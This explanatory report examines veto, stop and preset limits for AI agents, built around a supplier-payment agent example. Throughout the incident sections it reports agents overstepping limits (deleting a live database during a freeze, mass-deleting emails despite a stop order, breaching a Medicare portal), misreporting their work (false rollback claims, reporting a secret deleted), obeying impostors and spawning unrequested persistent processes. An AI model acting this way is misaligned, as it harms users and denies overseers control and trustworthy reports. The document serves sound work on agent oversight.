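# Operator Veto and Stop Rights for AI Agents That Take Sensitive Actions

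## Agents, operators and the points at which a person can intervene

An AI agent is a computer system in which a model, usually a large language model, chooses steps towards a goal and a program carries them out through tools such as email, databases or payment services. Unlike a chatbot that only returns text, an agent can pay an invoice, delete a file, send a message or change a customer's record, often before anyone has checked the action. Veto rights let people block a single action before it takes effect, and stop rights let them halt the agent while it is running. Organisations combine both with preset limits, enforced by software, on what the agent may do.

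There is no consensus on what exactly counts as an agent, according to the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance for companies from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA). The AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, does not define the term either. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Under EU Law*, regard the omission as deliberate. Legislators wrote the Act for AI systems in general, and an agent meets every element of its definition of an AI system.

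### How output becomes action

A language model only produces text. To turn it into an agent, developers connect it to ordinary software called the agent program, which engineers often call the harness. The program gives the model a list of tools and the format for requesting them. To request a payment, for example, the model outputs the name of a payment function, a payee, an amount and a currency. The program extracts the request, checks it against any rules the company has set, attaches the access key the bank requires and sends the instruction. The bank's computer authenticates the sender, checks the fields, records the instruction and returns a result. The program adds that result to the model's next input, and the cycle repeats until the model's output marks the task as finished.

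*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026), a review of research up to August 2026, describes the cycle this way: "The model proposes, the harness mediates, and the environment changes." It writes the whole system as S = (M, H, E, U), where M is the model, H the harness, E the environment in which actions have consequences, and U the user or institution that delegates authority. This shorthand separates a model's ability from its authority to act, which people often confuse. A much weaker model can have broad access rights while one that reasons well has no authority to act. The damage an error can do therefore depends at least as much on the harness as on the model.

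The useful place to control a payment is between the model's request and the bank's receipt of an instruction, while the payment is still only a line of text inside a program that the company can configure. Spending caps and approval requirements belong there. An instruction to the model such as "never pay more than €10,000 without asking" is weaker, because it changes what the model is likely to request but not what the program will execute.

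IMDA distinguishes two properties that a company can set more or less independently. An agent's action-space is the range of things it can do, which depends on its tools and what it is permitted to do with them. Its autonomy is how much it can decide for itself how to proceed, which depends on its instructions and on how closely people are involved. For example, an agent that can only read invoices cannot make payments, even if it runs unattended all night.

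Zhu and Cai point out that a structured request, which names an operation and its details, is comparatively easy to check before execution. Some agents instead use a screen, mouse and keyboard as a person would. A request to click at a certain spot on the screen gives a checking program far less information than a request to pay a named supplier a stated sum.

### Who the operator is

The operator is the person or team in an organisation responsible for a running agent, with the authority to review, veto or stop it. This role is easy to confuse with two others. In a finance department, for example, the operator is the payments supervisor who watches over the agent, not the finance director who decides that it should pay the suppliers, or the suppliers, who may bear the consequences when something goes wrong. Zhu and Cai distinguish the same three roles, partly because they think that people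 too readily take an available takeover button as proof of effective control.

The AI Act gives "operator" a much wider meaning. *Article 3*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, defines an operator as "a provider, product manufacturer, deployer, authorised representative, importer or distributor". A provider is a person or body that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer is a person or body that uses an AI system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. According to *Subject Roles in the EU AI Act* (2025), the Act uses a collective word so that common rules can apply to all these actors while each keeps separate duties.

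Under the Act, an importer that has never seen the agent run is thus an operator, and so is the company that employs the payments supervisor, but the supervisor herself is not. The closest equivalent to her role is in the Act's rules on human oversight of high-risk systems, the class subject to its strictest requirements. The European Commission's *Article 14* refers to "natural persons to whom human oversight is assigned".

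EU bodies do not all use "operator" in the same way, however. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a briefing from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), defines human oversight as the active involvement of at least one "human operator" who monitors the system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene. This narrow sense of "operator" is the one that matters for veto and stop rights. If a contract promises "operator oversight" without defining "operator", a vendor might claim to satisfy it by monitoring the software remotely, even if nobody in the finance department can block a payment.

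### An agent that pays suppliers

Nannini and colleagues list finance and accounting as one of nine common categories of agent. They describe an agent that does the work of accounts payable, the part of a finance department that pays suppliers. It extracts data from invoices, checks it against purchase orders, routes the invoices for approval and triggers payment, working through the company's accounting system and the bank's software interfaces.

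A mid-sized manufacturer might use an agent of this kind and also let it update suppliers' bank details in the company's records. The agent could then read the mailbox that receives supplier invoices, read the purchase order register, write to the supplier register and submit payments to the bank. The software firm that developed and sells the agent would be its provider, the manufacturer would be the deployer, and a payments supervisor in the finance department would be the operator.

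This agent is a good test of control because it can change suppliers' bank details. Suppliers do change banks, and someone has to enter the new account number. But that number determines where every later payment to the supplier goes, and a payment to the wrong account can look normal, with the right supplier, the right amount and a matching order.

### One payment, four moments

A supplier sends an invoice for €18,400 and a note saying it has changed banks. The agent finds the matching order, enters the new account number and prepares to pay.

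The payment is permitted if the agent has a payment tool, the tool covers this supplier, and the sum is under any cap. The company sets these rules before the invoice arrives. The payment is proposed once the model emits the request, executed once the agent program has sent the instruction and the bank has accepted it, and settled once the money has reached the recipient's account. Settlement may follow execution by a day if the bank processes payments in batches, or by a few seconds if the transfer is instant.

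Each safeguard has its own place on this line.

| Safeguard | Where it acts | Effect on the €18,400 payment |
|---|---|---|
| Advance limit: a software rule that forbids an action, caps it or makes it depend on approval | Permitted | With a cap of €10,000 per payment, the agent program refuses the request |
| Approval gate: the action waits and does not happen unless the operator approves it | Between proposed and executed | The money stays put for as long as the supervisor does nothing |
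| Veto window: a fixed time in which the operator may block an action that otherwise goes ahead | Between proposed and executed | The money leaves after, say, two hours unless the supervisor blocks it |
| Stop: an interruption of the running agent, whatever it is doing | Any moment, but on the agent and not on the payment | The agent sends nothing further; a payment that the bank has accepted continues |
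| Override: setting aside or reversing an output or action after the system has produced it | Here, after execution | The company asks the bank to cancel, or after settlement asks for the money back |

An approval gate and a veto window may look identical on the supervisor's screen. If she doesn't respond, the approval gate holds the payment, while the veto window lets it go through when the time runs out. Both let her stop a particular payment before it leaves, which is a different power from the other three.

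If she distrusts the note about the new bank and vetoes the payment, the €18,400 stays with the company. But the agent keeps running and paying other invoices. The new account number also stays in the register, so next month's payment to the supplier will go to that account unless someone corrects the entry.

If she notices the note only at 10:05, two minutes after the bank accepted the instruction, stopping the agent prevents further payments but does not affect the €18,400, because the stop acts only on the agent. To get the money back she needs an override, which for a payment means a request whose success depends on the bank and, after settlement, often on the recipient as well. If the recipient is a fraudster, the request may well fail. Putting the old account number back into the register is also an override, and it takes a minute. The speed and reliability of an override therefore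 depend on the action being reversed, even when the same agent took both actions within the same minute.

If the supervisor stops the agent halfway through an update, the register may hold the name of the new bank next to the old account number. Engineers and lawyers therefore ask for a halt in a safe state, meaning the system causes no further harm and leaves no dangerous half-finished work. Article 14 lists the ability to disregard, override or reverse a system's output separately from the ability to interrupt the system through a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state. These rules apply to high-risk systems, and an agent that only pays invoices would not ordinarily be one.

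Even a stop may reach less far than the operator assumes. In *The Law of Stop*, a law article on how legal systems allocate the power to halt machines, Perez (2026) writes that with agents "a stop at one point may leave the activity running elsewhere". For example, halting an agent on the manufacturer's server will not necessarily halt a second agent to which it has passed part of the work. Perez argues more broadly that stopping is an institutional practice that requires more than a technical switch. Somebody must have the authority to use the switch and good enough evidence to justify using it.

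### In the loop and on the loop

A human in the loop approves each action before it takes effect. A human on the loop watches the agent work and may intervene, but the agent does not wait for approval. In the accounts-payable example, the supervisor is in the loop if every payment has an approval gate. She is on the loop if she instead has a veto window or a stop control and is watching the agent.

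The phrases are familiar from arguments about autonomous weapons, but *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) describes their use as a framework for AI governance generally. It cites a White House rule that forbids agencies to use AI intended to remove the human "in the loop" from actions critical to a presidential decision to use nuclear weapons. DiNapoli thinks the phrase appeals to people because it is simple.

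The terms are simple, but sources don't agree on what they mean. The European expert guidelines reproduced in *Human Agency and Oversight* define "in the loop" as the capability for human intervention in every decision cycle, which they describe as "neither possible nor desirable" in many cases. Their definition of "on the loop" includes intervention during the system's design as well as monitoring in operation. A person who helped design the payment agent and then left the company would hardly be on the loop in the sense of watching it now.

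IMDA instead uses four degrees of human involvement, from closest to loosest. In the first, a person reviews and approves every action. In the second, the agent needs approval at significant steps, such as writing to a database or making a payment, and the person can pause it or take over at any time. In the third, it needs approval only at critical steps or failures, such as a payment above a set amount. In the fourth, it needs no approval, though the company may audit its actions afterwards. This scale fits real deployments better than "in the loop" and "on the loop" do, because a supervisor can be in the loop for some payments and at most on the loop for others. For example, a company can require approval for a payment of €50,000 but not for one of €80.

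Figures on practice are scarce. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, draws on nearly a million tool requests from the company's customers. About 73 per cent of the requests appeared to have a human in the loop in some way, and 80 per cent came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions or required approval. Only 0.8 per cent of the actions appeared irreversible.

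These numbers warrant some caution because they cover one company's customers, Anthropic's own model did the classifying, and "in some way" is a much looser test than approval of each action. Almost half of the requests came from software engineering, where people can often undo a bad edit, and finance accounted for no more than a few per cent.

The same study also examined Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which by default asks the user to approve every action. Users with fewer than 50 sessions switched off all approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was above 40 per cent. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in, which amounts to a move from in the loop to on the loop.

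That reading is plausible, but users did not always interrupt because something was going wrong. The most common reason, at 32 per cent, was to supply missing technical context or corrections, and in another 17 per cent of cases users found the agent slow, stuck or excessive. It is also unclear how far habits from programming carry over to payments, where the money may already be gone if a person steps in a minute late.

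"Decision automation without operator oversight" describes an agent program that executes the model's requests as they arrive, with nobody approving them and nobody watching who could intervene. The manufacturer's agent would fit this description if it paid invoices overnight while the supervisor slept and no alert could reach her. A spending cap would still apply, but it is a rule, and no person would be judging the individual payment.

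Reading the log at nine would not put her back on the loop either. The EDPS defines real-time oversight as oversight during the period when a person can still intervene before an output takes effect. It treats review of a sample of past decisions as retrospective, since the harm may already have happened. The EDPS also considers a decision to be in effect automated if the reviewer accepts the output mainly because a machine produced it, even if that reviewer clicked "approve".

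## How harm arises when nobody reviews an agent's actions

When a payments supervisor opens the log at nine, everything the agent did overnight has already taken effect. Most of it is probably fine, but the rest can go wrong in several ways, and a person watching the screen could have prevented some of them much more easily than others.

### Errors that take effect at once

If a chatbot gets a supplier's account number wrong, someone still has to read the number and type it into the bank's form before any money moves, and may well notice the error. A payment agent that makes the same mistake writes the wrong number into the supplier register and uses it for the next transfer. The agent's model may be as accurate as the chatbot's, but the company has removed the person who used to enter the number and who also checked it, though nobody called that check a safeguard.

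In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) observed such errors in a live laboratory. They gave agents running on OpenClaw, an open-source agent program, their own email accounts, file storage and chat access, and invited twenty AI researchers to spend two weeks trying to break them. In one case, a researcher emailed an agent a secret and later asked it to delete the message. The agent had no tool for deleting a single email, so it asked the researcher for confirmation and then wiped its whole local email setup. It did not ask its owner, who had to reinstall the setup by hand.

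The agent also reported that the secret was gone, although the owner could still see the message on the email provider's website. Shapira and colleagues found several cases like this, in which an agent's report did not match the actual state of the system. For the payments supervisor, a log written by the model is therefore poor evidence of what happened overnight, and the bank's own replies are better evidence.

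### The same error, many times over

If the payment agent takes 2,000 actions a day and gets 0.1 per cent of them wrong, it makes an average of two errors a day. The chance of at least one error on a given day is about 86 per cent (1 − 0.999^2000). A clerk with the same error rate who handles 40 invoices a day would make a mistake about once every 25 working days.

This calculation treats the errors as independent, but an agent's errors are often correlated because the same model applies the same instructions to every invoice. If it reads the point in "18.400" as a decimal point, it will probably make the same mistake for every supplier who writes thousands that way. A wrong account number in the register also affects every later payment to that supplier.

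In an extreme case with the same average, the agent makes no errors on 999 days out of 1,000, and on the remaining day a flaw spoils all 2,000 actions. The error rate is still 0.1 per cent, or an average of two errors a day. If errors were independent, a day with more than ten would occur about once in 120,000 days, or roughly once in three centuries. With correlated errors, the agent has a day with 2,000 of them about once every three years. Testing may not reveal the flaw either, because there is a 61 per cent chance that it won't appear in 500 trial days. Correlation concentrates the errors on one day, and the loss that day may be more than the company can absorb.

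TechRadar's *'I broke something'* reports that a developer told Claude Code to make repairs on copies and leave the working files alone. Ten of eleven jobs went well. The last involved rebuilding a test copy that contained 614 junctions, which look like ordinary Windows folders but point to another location, in this case the live files. The agent's cleanup followed the junctions and deleted 48,218 live files.

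The cleanup script deleted 48,218 live files in 103 seconds, about 470 a second, which was too fast for anyone to review the deletions one by one. But a person could have reviewed the script before it ran, since all the deletions came from a single decision by the agent. The damage extended to the project's stored history. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* quotes a Reddit post in which the developer admits having no usable backup. Both articles rest on that one post, which has since disappeared.

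Even someone who is watching an agent may be too slow to stop it. In February 2026 Summer Yue, who directs alignment research at Meta's superintelligence lab, connected an OpenClaw agent to her main inbox. TechBriefly (2026) reports that she had told it to suggest emails to archive or delete and to take no action until she said so. It had performed well for weeks on a low-stakes test inbox, but it deleted more than 200 emails from her real one. Krebs on Security (2026) describes screenshots of Yue's instant messages ordering it to stop. *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’* (Ahmed, 2026) recounts that she could not halt it from her phone and had to run to the computer that hosted it.

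Ahmed attributes the failure to the inbox's size and mentions "compaction effects". A model can take in only a limited amount of text, so the agent program condenses older material as it works, and a rule that exists only as a sentence in that material can be lost. That would explain why the agent followed the rule on the small inbox but not on the large one, though the reports rely on Yue's own posts.

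Yue was, in effect, on the loop because she saw the deletions and gave the right order. But the agent received her order as just another message and still had access to the mailbox. Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* makes the general point that an instruction to stop does little if the agent can keep using its tools.

### Drift

Some harms occur without any single wrong step. Each action follows sensibly from the one before, but the sequence leads to an outcome the owner would never have allowed.

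An agent in *Agents of Chaos* published the names of six researchers without their consent, and one of them complained. The agent apologised and offered to remove his name. He rejected this and each later offer as inadequate, and the agent's concessions grew. It deleted all the researchers' names from its memory files, disclosed what it had removed, agreed to leave the chat server and stopped answering other users, but it refused to erase its entire memory file. After more than an hour, its owner wrote that the server belonged to the agent and that the agent should kick out anyone who wanted it to leave. The agent immediately reversed course. The owner could have ended the episode at any point with one message if he had been following it.

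Other drift in the same study involved no emotional pressure. When a researcher asked an agent to check a file for changes, it set up two background programs with no end condition and reported that the setup was complete. Two agents that a researcher had told to respond to each other's messages kept going for at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens, the word fragments used to measure model use. That many tokens cost little. The larger problem is that a passing request had turned into permanent processes on the owner's server, and the agents had started designing a coordination protocol that nobody had asked for.

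The payment agent could drift in a similar way. A supplier writes that it urgently needs its money, so the agent brings the due date forward. The payment is above the cap, so the agent splits it in two. The second half has no matching order, so the agent attaches it to an older one. Each log entry includes a reason, and a supervisor who looked at either payment alone might approve it.

### More access than the task needs

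An agent's error can damage only what the agent has access to. In July 2025 the software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing a coding agent from Replit, whose platform builds software from plain-language requests. Fortune (2025) reported that changes were frozen and that the agent had explicit instructions not to proceed without human approval. The agent still deleted the live database, which held data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies.

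The agent reported that the deletion took seconds, so Lemkin had no realistic chance to step in once it had begun and could only repair the damage afterwards. The agent wrongly told him that a rollback, which restores an earlier version, would not work, but he recovered the data. The Stack pointed out that Replit's quick-start guide already described a rollback that covered database changes.

When Lemkin asked for an explanation, the agent replied that it had panicked. This is weak evidence about the cause, because a model produces its explanations in the same way as the rest of its text, including the false statement about the rollback. Replit's changes are more informative. Its chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced automatic separation between the development and production databases, a better rollback and a planning-only mode. An agent helping to develop software seldom needs to write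 to live customer records, and without that access the same command would have destroyed only test data.

Unreviewed agents seem to keep causing harm. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes an agent that had access to a production server and wiped a finished television season.

Shapira and colleagues gave their agents very wide access, including unrestricted use of the command line and the ability to rewrite their own operating instructions. Their findings therefore apply best to loosely configured agents. Such configurations are not unusual, however. Shapira and colleagues note that OpenClaw, when installed on a personal computer, can by default reach all the files, passwords and services on it.

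The manufacturer's agent has a milder version of the same problem. It needs read access to the supplier register to pay an invoice, but not write access. Because it has both, misjudging a single email is enough for it to change the account number and send the money to the new account.

### Requests from people with no authority

Anyone who can get a message to an agent can try to give it instructions. The model receives both the owner's orders and a stranger's email as text, and the text alone does not prove who wrote it.

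In *Agents of Chaos*, a researcher changed their display name on the chat service Discord to that of an agent's owner. The agent refused to cooperate in the channel where the two had already been talking, because the account's permanent ID had not changed. The researcher then opened a new private channel, where the agent had no record of the earlier exchange and accepted the name. On the impostor's orders, it deleted the files that held its memory, tool settings and records of past conversations, then changed its own name and reassigned administrative access. The owner was not in the private channel, so he had no chance to object before the agent deleted the files.

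The damage was confined to an experiment, but the weakness is general. Shapira and colleagues suggest giving the agent the owner's permanent ID. This would help on Discord, but they note that an agent working across several services may have no such stable identifier.

The agents were generally less careful with harmful requests when those requests looked routine. Another researcher claimed to be in a hurry and obtained a list of 124 emails, with senders and subjects, and then the text of nine, none of which concerned him. A different agent refused a direct request for a social security number in an email but disclosed the number, along with bank details, when asked for the email itself.

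*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes a milder case, a commercial trial in which Anthropic put its model Claude in charge of a small office shop, with authority to choose stock and set prices. Claude sold metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to employees who asked for them. A later version with better oversight tools did much better in Anthropic's offices. However, the same system lost over $1,000 at the Wall Street Journal and gave away a games console. The customers had no authority over prices, but they could get them lowered by asking.

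The supplier's note about a new bank belongs in this category. Fraudsters sent such notes to human clerks long before agents paid invoices. A clerk who finds the note odd can call the supplier on the old number, but an agent will make a similar check only if someone has built that step into its work.

### Breaches that nobody noticed

People can intervene in an agent's actions only if someone notices them. In July 2026, during an internal test at OpenAI, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately communicated with one another, and some 700 of them joined an attack that compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Hugging Face, not OpenAI, detected and halted the intrusion, without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents four days later, according to Perez.

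OpenAI reviewed its past runs because of the attack and found an earlier breach in Australia. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs it from documents tabled in the Australian parliament. OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked its public models' usual safeguards, to research medical spending. The agent tried and failed to obtain non-public data from one government institute. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, the national health insurance system, and retrieved public and non-public data.

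OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent reached patient records, personal information or passwords, or deleted anything. The direct loss was therefore small, but Services Australia, which runs Medicare, took the portal offline and the government set up a taskforce.

The delay in discovering and reporting the breach is more troubling than the data involved. OpenAI had recorded the breach internally by 12 August but notified Services Australia only on 10 September, 83 days after the event, through an inbox meant for tips from the public. The agency read the email the next day and shut the portal on 15 September. Nobody intervened in June because nobody who could have intervened knew about the breach. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed at a parliamentary hearing that the breach might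 never have come to light without the company's email.

At the same hearing, on 6 October, Kwon apologised and said the company should have given notice even with partial information, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). He also said OpenAI now monitors models in training in real time, with an alarm for unintended contact with the internet. This monitoring allowed the company to report a later breach in New South Wales within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. If that account is right, someone could have noticed the Medicare breach far sooner with better monitoring.

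Both incidents involved research systems with reduced safeguards, so they are poor evidence of how often an invoice agent would do anything similar. The difficulty of detecting harm applies more readily to an invoice agent. A wrong account number in the supplier register triggers no alert, and the manufacturer may learn of it only when the real supplier asks why it hasn't been paid.

### The case for leaving agents unreviewed

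This doesn't mean that a person should review every action. At 30 seconds each, 2,000 actions take nearly 17 hours to review, or about two people's working day. If 0.1 per cent of actions are errors, a reviewer who misses nothing still spends over eight hours for each error caught. At €40 an hour, that is about €330. This is worth paying when the typical error sends €18,400 to a stranger, but not when it puts an invoice in the wrong folder. An agent that needs approval for everything also gets little done overnight.

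Gardhouse and colleagues think the AI Act is poorly suited to agents, but they also think agents could bring substantial productivity gains. Much of that gain comes from not needing a person at every step, and a rule that required one at every step would eliminate most of it.

These incidents are weak evidence of how often agents fail, because news reports select for failure. We know that ten of the developer's eleven repair jobs went well only because the eleventh went so badly, and there must be many developers whose jobs all went well and who posted nothing. Perez has collected some 1,400 incidents of AI harm, but even a list that long doesn't include the total number of actions agents took. The same few disasters could come from a million unreviewed actions or from a hundred billion, and these would justify very different policies.

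The number of failures is uncertain as well. Fortune (2026) reports that a swarm of OpenAI's agents hijacked a German wiki site in another incident, and that OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters had written about it. OpenAI has since told more than 100 organisations worldwide about security incidents involving its agents. So incident lists leave out nearly all the successes and an unknown share of the failures, and nobody can correct for both omissions.

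*Agents of Chaos* was designed to show that vulnerabilities exist, for which one example is enough, not to estimate failure rates. It also lists attacks that failed. One agent refused more than 14 variations of a trick that used fake administrator tags, and several researchers failed at another attack before one of them found a way to make it work. Even when told to act autonomously, the agents usually went back to their owners for detailed instructions.

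A company can estimate a failure rate better than the press can, because its logs include the actions that went well. It can check a random sample, but it needs a large one to show that errors are rare. If all 300 actions in a sample are correct, the true error rate could still be as high as 1 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. Lowering that limit to 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000 actions, all correct. These limits hold only if errors are roughly independent and future work resembles the sample, and Yue's real inbox did not resemble her test inbox.

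The stakes also vary greatly from one action to the next. In Anthropic's study, 0.8 per cent of actions appeared irreversible. At that rate, 16 of the payment agent's 2,000 daily actions would be irreversible, and the supervisor could read those in eight minutes. The true share is probably higher for an agent that moves money. But most of its work is reading invoices and matching them to orders, and a mistake there does little harm until it leads to a payment or a change in the supplier register.

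## Sensitive actions and the limits set on them in advance

If the payments supervisor can check only a few of the agent's 2,000 daily actions, the company has to decide beforehand which ones. The obvious candidates are sensitive actions, where an error would be costly, hard to reverse, or harmful to a person's rights, money, health or safety. Whether an action is sensitive depends on the consequences of an error, not how likely one is. Even if an agent gets 999 payments in 1,000 right, each payment is sensitive if a mistake would send €18,400 to a stranger.

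### What makes an action sensitive

Five criteria help to sort actions. Reversibility is whether the company can undo the action, and how quickly. Size of loss is how much an error would cost. Effect on people includes harm that never appears in the company's accounts. For example, a sole trader may lose the next contract because of a wrong note about late deliveries, at no cost to the manufacturer. Reach beyond the organisation matters because the company can correct its own register alone but needs the recipient's cooperation to get back an email or a payment. An action is novel if the agent has rarely or never handled such a case. The company knows less about how often the agent will get a novel action wrong, though the action isn't necessarily more harmful.

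Published schemes use different subsets of these criteria. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) classifies actions by reversibility and impact alone. *OpenAI Agent Design Patterns*, a summary of OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents*, describes rating each tool low, medium or high by reversibility, level of access and financial impact. A purely financial measure would miss the sole trader's lost contract. IMDA comes closest to including novelty. It recommends approval for high-stakes and irreversible actions, and also for atypical behaviour, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median.

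IMDA also reproduces a scheme from Dayos, a company that automates office work. Dayos scored each type of internal IT request by severity, reversibility and whether a person could realistically review it at each step. The last criterion depends more on the reviewer than on the action. A dangerous action is still dangerous when nobody has time to check it, so a company that can't review one should forbid or cap it.

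The schemes differ most in how they treat reading data. CodeBuddy, a programming agent from the Chinese technology company Tencent, reads files without approval, whereas IMDA counts access to sensitive data as a risk even if the agent can't change anything. They also differ on the most dangerous actions. The Dayos agent never touches security settings, while CodeBuddy may run almost any command if its user approves.

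OpenAI's Operator, an agent that used a web browser, asked for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, required the user to watch on sensitive sites such as email, and declined some high-risk tasks entirely. The *2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), which grew out of a meeting in Singapore in May 2026 and had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, describes these safeguards.

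Rating tools in this way is convenient but can mislead, because the same tool can take both trivial and serious actions. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a single click is high-risk if it confirms a destructive operation. The company should therefore rate each action by its effect where it can, and otherwise rate the tool by its worst likely effect.

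### Forbid, permit, ask

To enforce limits set in advance, the agent program compares each request with a list of rules. In the process Huang and Zhou describe, the program first checks the forbid rules and refuses any request that matches one, regardless of the other rules. It then checks the permit rules, which let low-risk actions through without the supervisor's review. Any request that matches neither kind of rule goes to a person.

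Suppose the manufacturer forbids deleting payment records, permits reading invoices, and permits payments of up to €10,000 to accounts that have been in the register for at least 90 days. The model requests a payment of €18,400 to the account number it entered this morning. No rule forbids this payment, but the amount is too high and the account too new for the rule that permits payments, so the request goes to the supervisor. She would also receive a request that nobody had foreseen, such as a payment in a cryptocurrency. The main advantage of sending a person the requests that no rule covers is that the company has to list what is safe, which is much easier than listing everything that could go wrong.

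The order in which an agent checks its rules can change the outcome. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code checks forbid rules first, then ask rules, which require confirmation, then permit rules. The first matching rule applies, even if a later one is more specific, so a permit rule can't make an exception to a forbid rule. Docker's agent software checks permit rules before ask rules.

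For example, a company might permit all payments to registered suppliers and add an ask rule for those above €10,000. In Claude Code's order, the €18,400 payment would wait for the supervisor. In Docker's order, it would go out without the supervisor's approval, because the permit rule would match first. An administrator who copied the rules from one program to the other would therefore change which payments need approval.

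The remaining actions don't always go to a person either. Claude Code asks the user in manual mode, but in auto mode an automated classifier reviews actions instead. Another mode skips the prompts, and Anthropic recommends it only for isolated environments where the agent can't cause damage. In Anthropic's kit for building other agents, requests that no rule decides can go to a function written by the developer, which could ask a supervisor or approve everything. IMDA recommends refusing by default if the supervisor is unreachable or if no policy covers a new kind of action.

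Rules can also fail to match requests they are meant to cover. A Claude Code rule that forbids "git push", the command that publishes code, doesn't match the same command with an option inserted between the two words. Anthropic warns that such a rule is not a security boundary and recommends sandboxing, which restricts the files and network connections available to the agent however it words its commands. Payment requests are easier to check because they have named fields, but a rule that compares only supplier names will allow a request with the right name and the wrong account number.

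### Access, amounts and rates

Lecture slides from UT Austin distinguish between what an agent can touch and when it must ask. The usual limit on what it can touch is least privilege, which Bengio and colleagues define as the minimum access an agent needs for its current task, adjusted as the task changes, with explicit authorisation for anything more. They consider it one of the clearest areas of agreement, with similar guidance from Singapore, the United States and China, although it is not yet an enforceable regulation.

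Developers have built some of these limits into their products. According to Bengio and colleagues, OpenAI's coding agent Codex runs with network access off by default and may edit files only in the active workspace. In Claude Code, a rule that forbids an entire tool removes it from the model's input. A narrower rule leaves the tool available and blocks only matching requests.

For the payment agent, least access mostly means being able to read the supplier register but not write to it. The manufacturer could give write access to a second agent that has no payment tool, in line with IMDA's advice to use several narrow agents instead of one with unrestricted access. A forged note about a new bank could then not cause the same agent to both change the register and make a payment. This separation helps only if someone also checks the change, because otherwise the payment agent will use whatever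 account number the second agent entered.

A limit must also cover every route to the same result. According to guidance from the University of Vermont, Claude Code can reach files through its built-in file tools or through commands it runs, and a control on one route doesn't automatically cover the other. The payment agent might also have a second route if it can upload a payment file to the bank's website, because a cap in the payment tool would not affect that file.

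Terminal 3, a Hong Kong data privacy company, describes a stricter arrangement for its own payroll agent in an IMDA case study. Before each monthly run, the human resources director issues a digital credential that lists the employee records the agent may use, the limits on expense claims, and a ceiling for the total bank transfer, equal to base salaries plus a margin. Secure hardware checks each action against the credential and blocks anything outside it. The agent works with reference codes and never receives salary figures or account numbers, so no message can trick it into revealing them. This description comes from the company itself and includes no failure rates. The design would also suit supplier payments, where the agent would request payment to supplier 4471 and the program would look up the account number.

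Caps on amount limit how much an agent can lose, and caps on rate give people time to notice a problem. The cleanup described earlier deleted 48,218 files in 103 seconds. At one file a second, it would have taken more than 13 hours, and the developer would probably have noticed. But one script made all the deletions, and the agent program may count running it as a single request. A rate limit therefore has to count effects, such as files deleted or payments made, rather than requests.

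### Why the rule belongs in the program

All these limits depend on software that checks each request after the model produces it. An instruction to the model is a weak substitute, as Summer Yue found, and Anthropic warns in its documentation that instructions don't change what Claude Code allows. Instructions also compete with everything else in the model's input, including a supplier's urgent email. IMDA adds that different users tend to write different instructions, while an organisation can define a rule in the system once and apply it to everyone.

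The rule must also be stored where the agent can't edit it. If the payment agent can write to the file that holds its caps, they still depend on the model's good behaviour. Claude Code therefore lets organisations put rules in managed settings that individual users can't override.

The weakness of fixed rules is that someone has to describe the danger in advance. It's easy to write a rule for payments over €10,000, but hard to write one for emails that pressure a supplier unfairly. IMDA thinks model-based safeguards can work best for risks that are hard to put into rules, such as harmful content. For a payment agent, it makes sense to set fixed rules for amounts, accounts and access rights, and to use a model to look for suspicious wording. The model may send a request to the supervisor but shouldn't be able to lift a cap.

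### When review pays

The €10,000 threshold in the example was just a round number. A company can calculate a better one from four quantities:

- p, the chance that the action is wrong
- L, the loss if it is wrong
- q, the share of errors that the reviewer catches
- c, the cost of one review

Without review, the expected loss is p × L. With review, it is p × L × (1 − q), because some errors still get through, and the company also pays c. Review is cheaper if p × L × (1 − q) + c is less than p × L, which simplifies to:

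**p × L × q > c**

Suppose that p = 0.002, q = 0.7 and c = €5. Reviewing a payment of €20,000 avoids an expected loss of 0.002 × 20,000 × 0.7 = €28, so it is worth the €5. Reviewing a payment of €500 avoids an expected loss of only €0.70, so it is not. Review breaks even at L = c / (p × q), or about €3,570. On these figures, the company should review payments above about that amount, a much lower threshold than €10,000.

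The result depends heavily on the inputs, which are all hard to measure. At €40 an hour, €5 pays for seven and a half minutes of review, enough to compare an invoice with its order. A 30-second glance costs about €0.33 and would lower the threshold to about €240 if q stayed at 0.7, but a hurried reviewer will probably catch fewer errors. How many fewer depends on the reviewer's skill, workload and information. The cost c should also include the cost of delays and of correct payments that the reviewer blocks by mistake.

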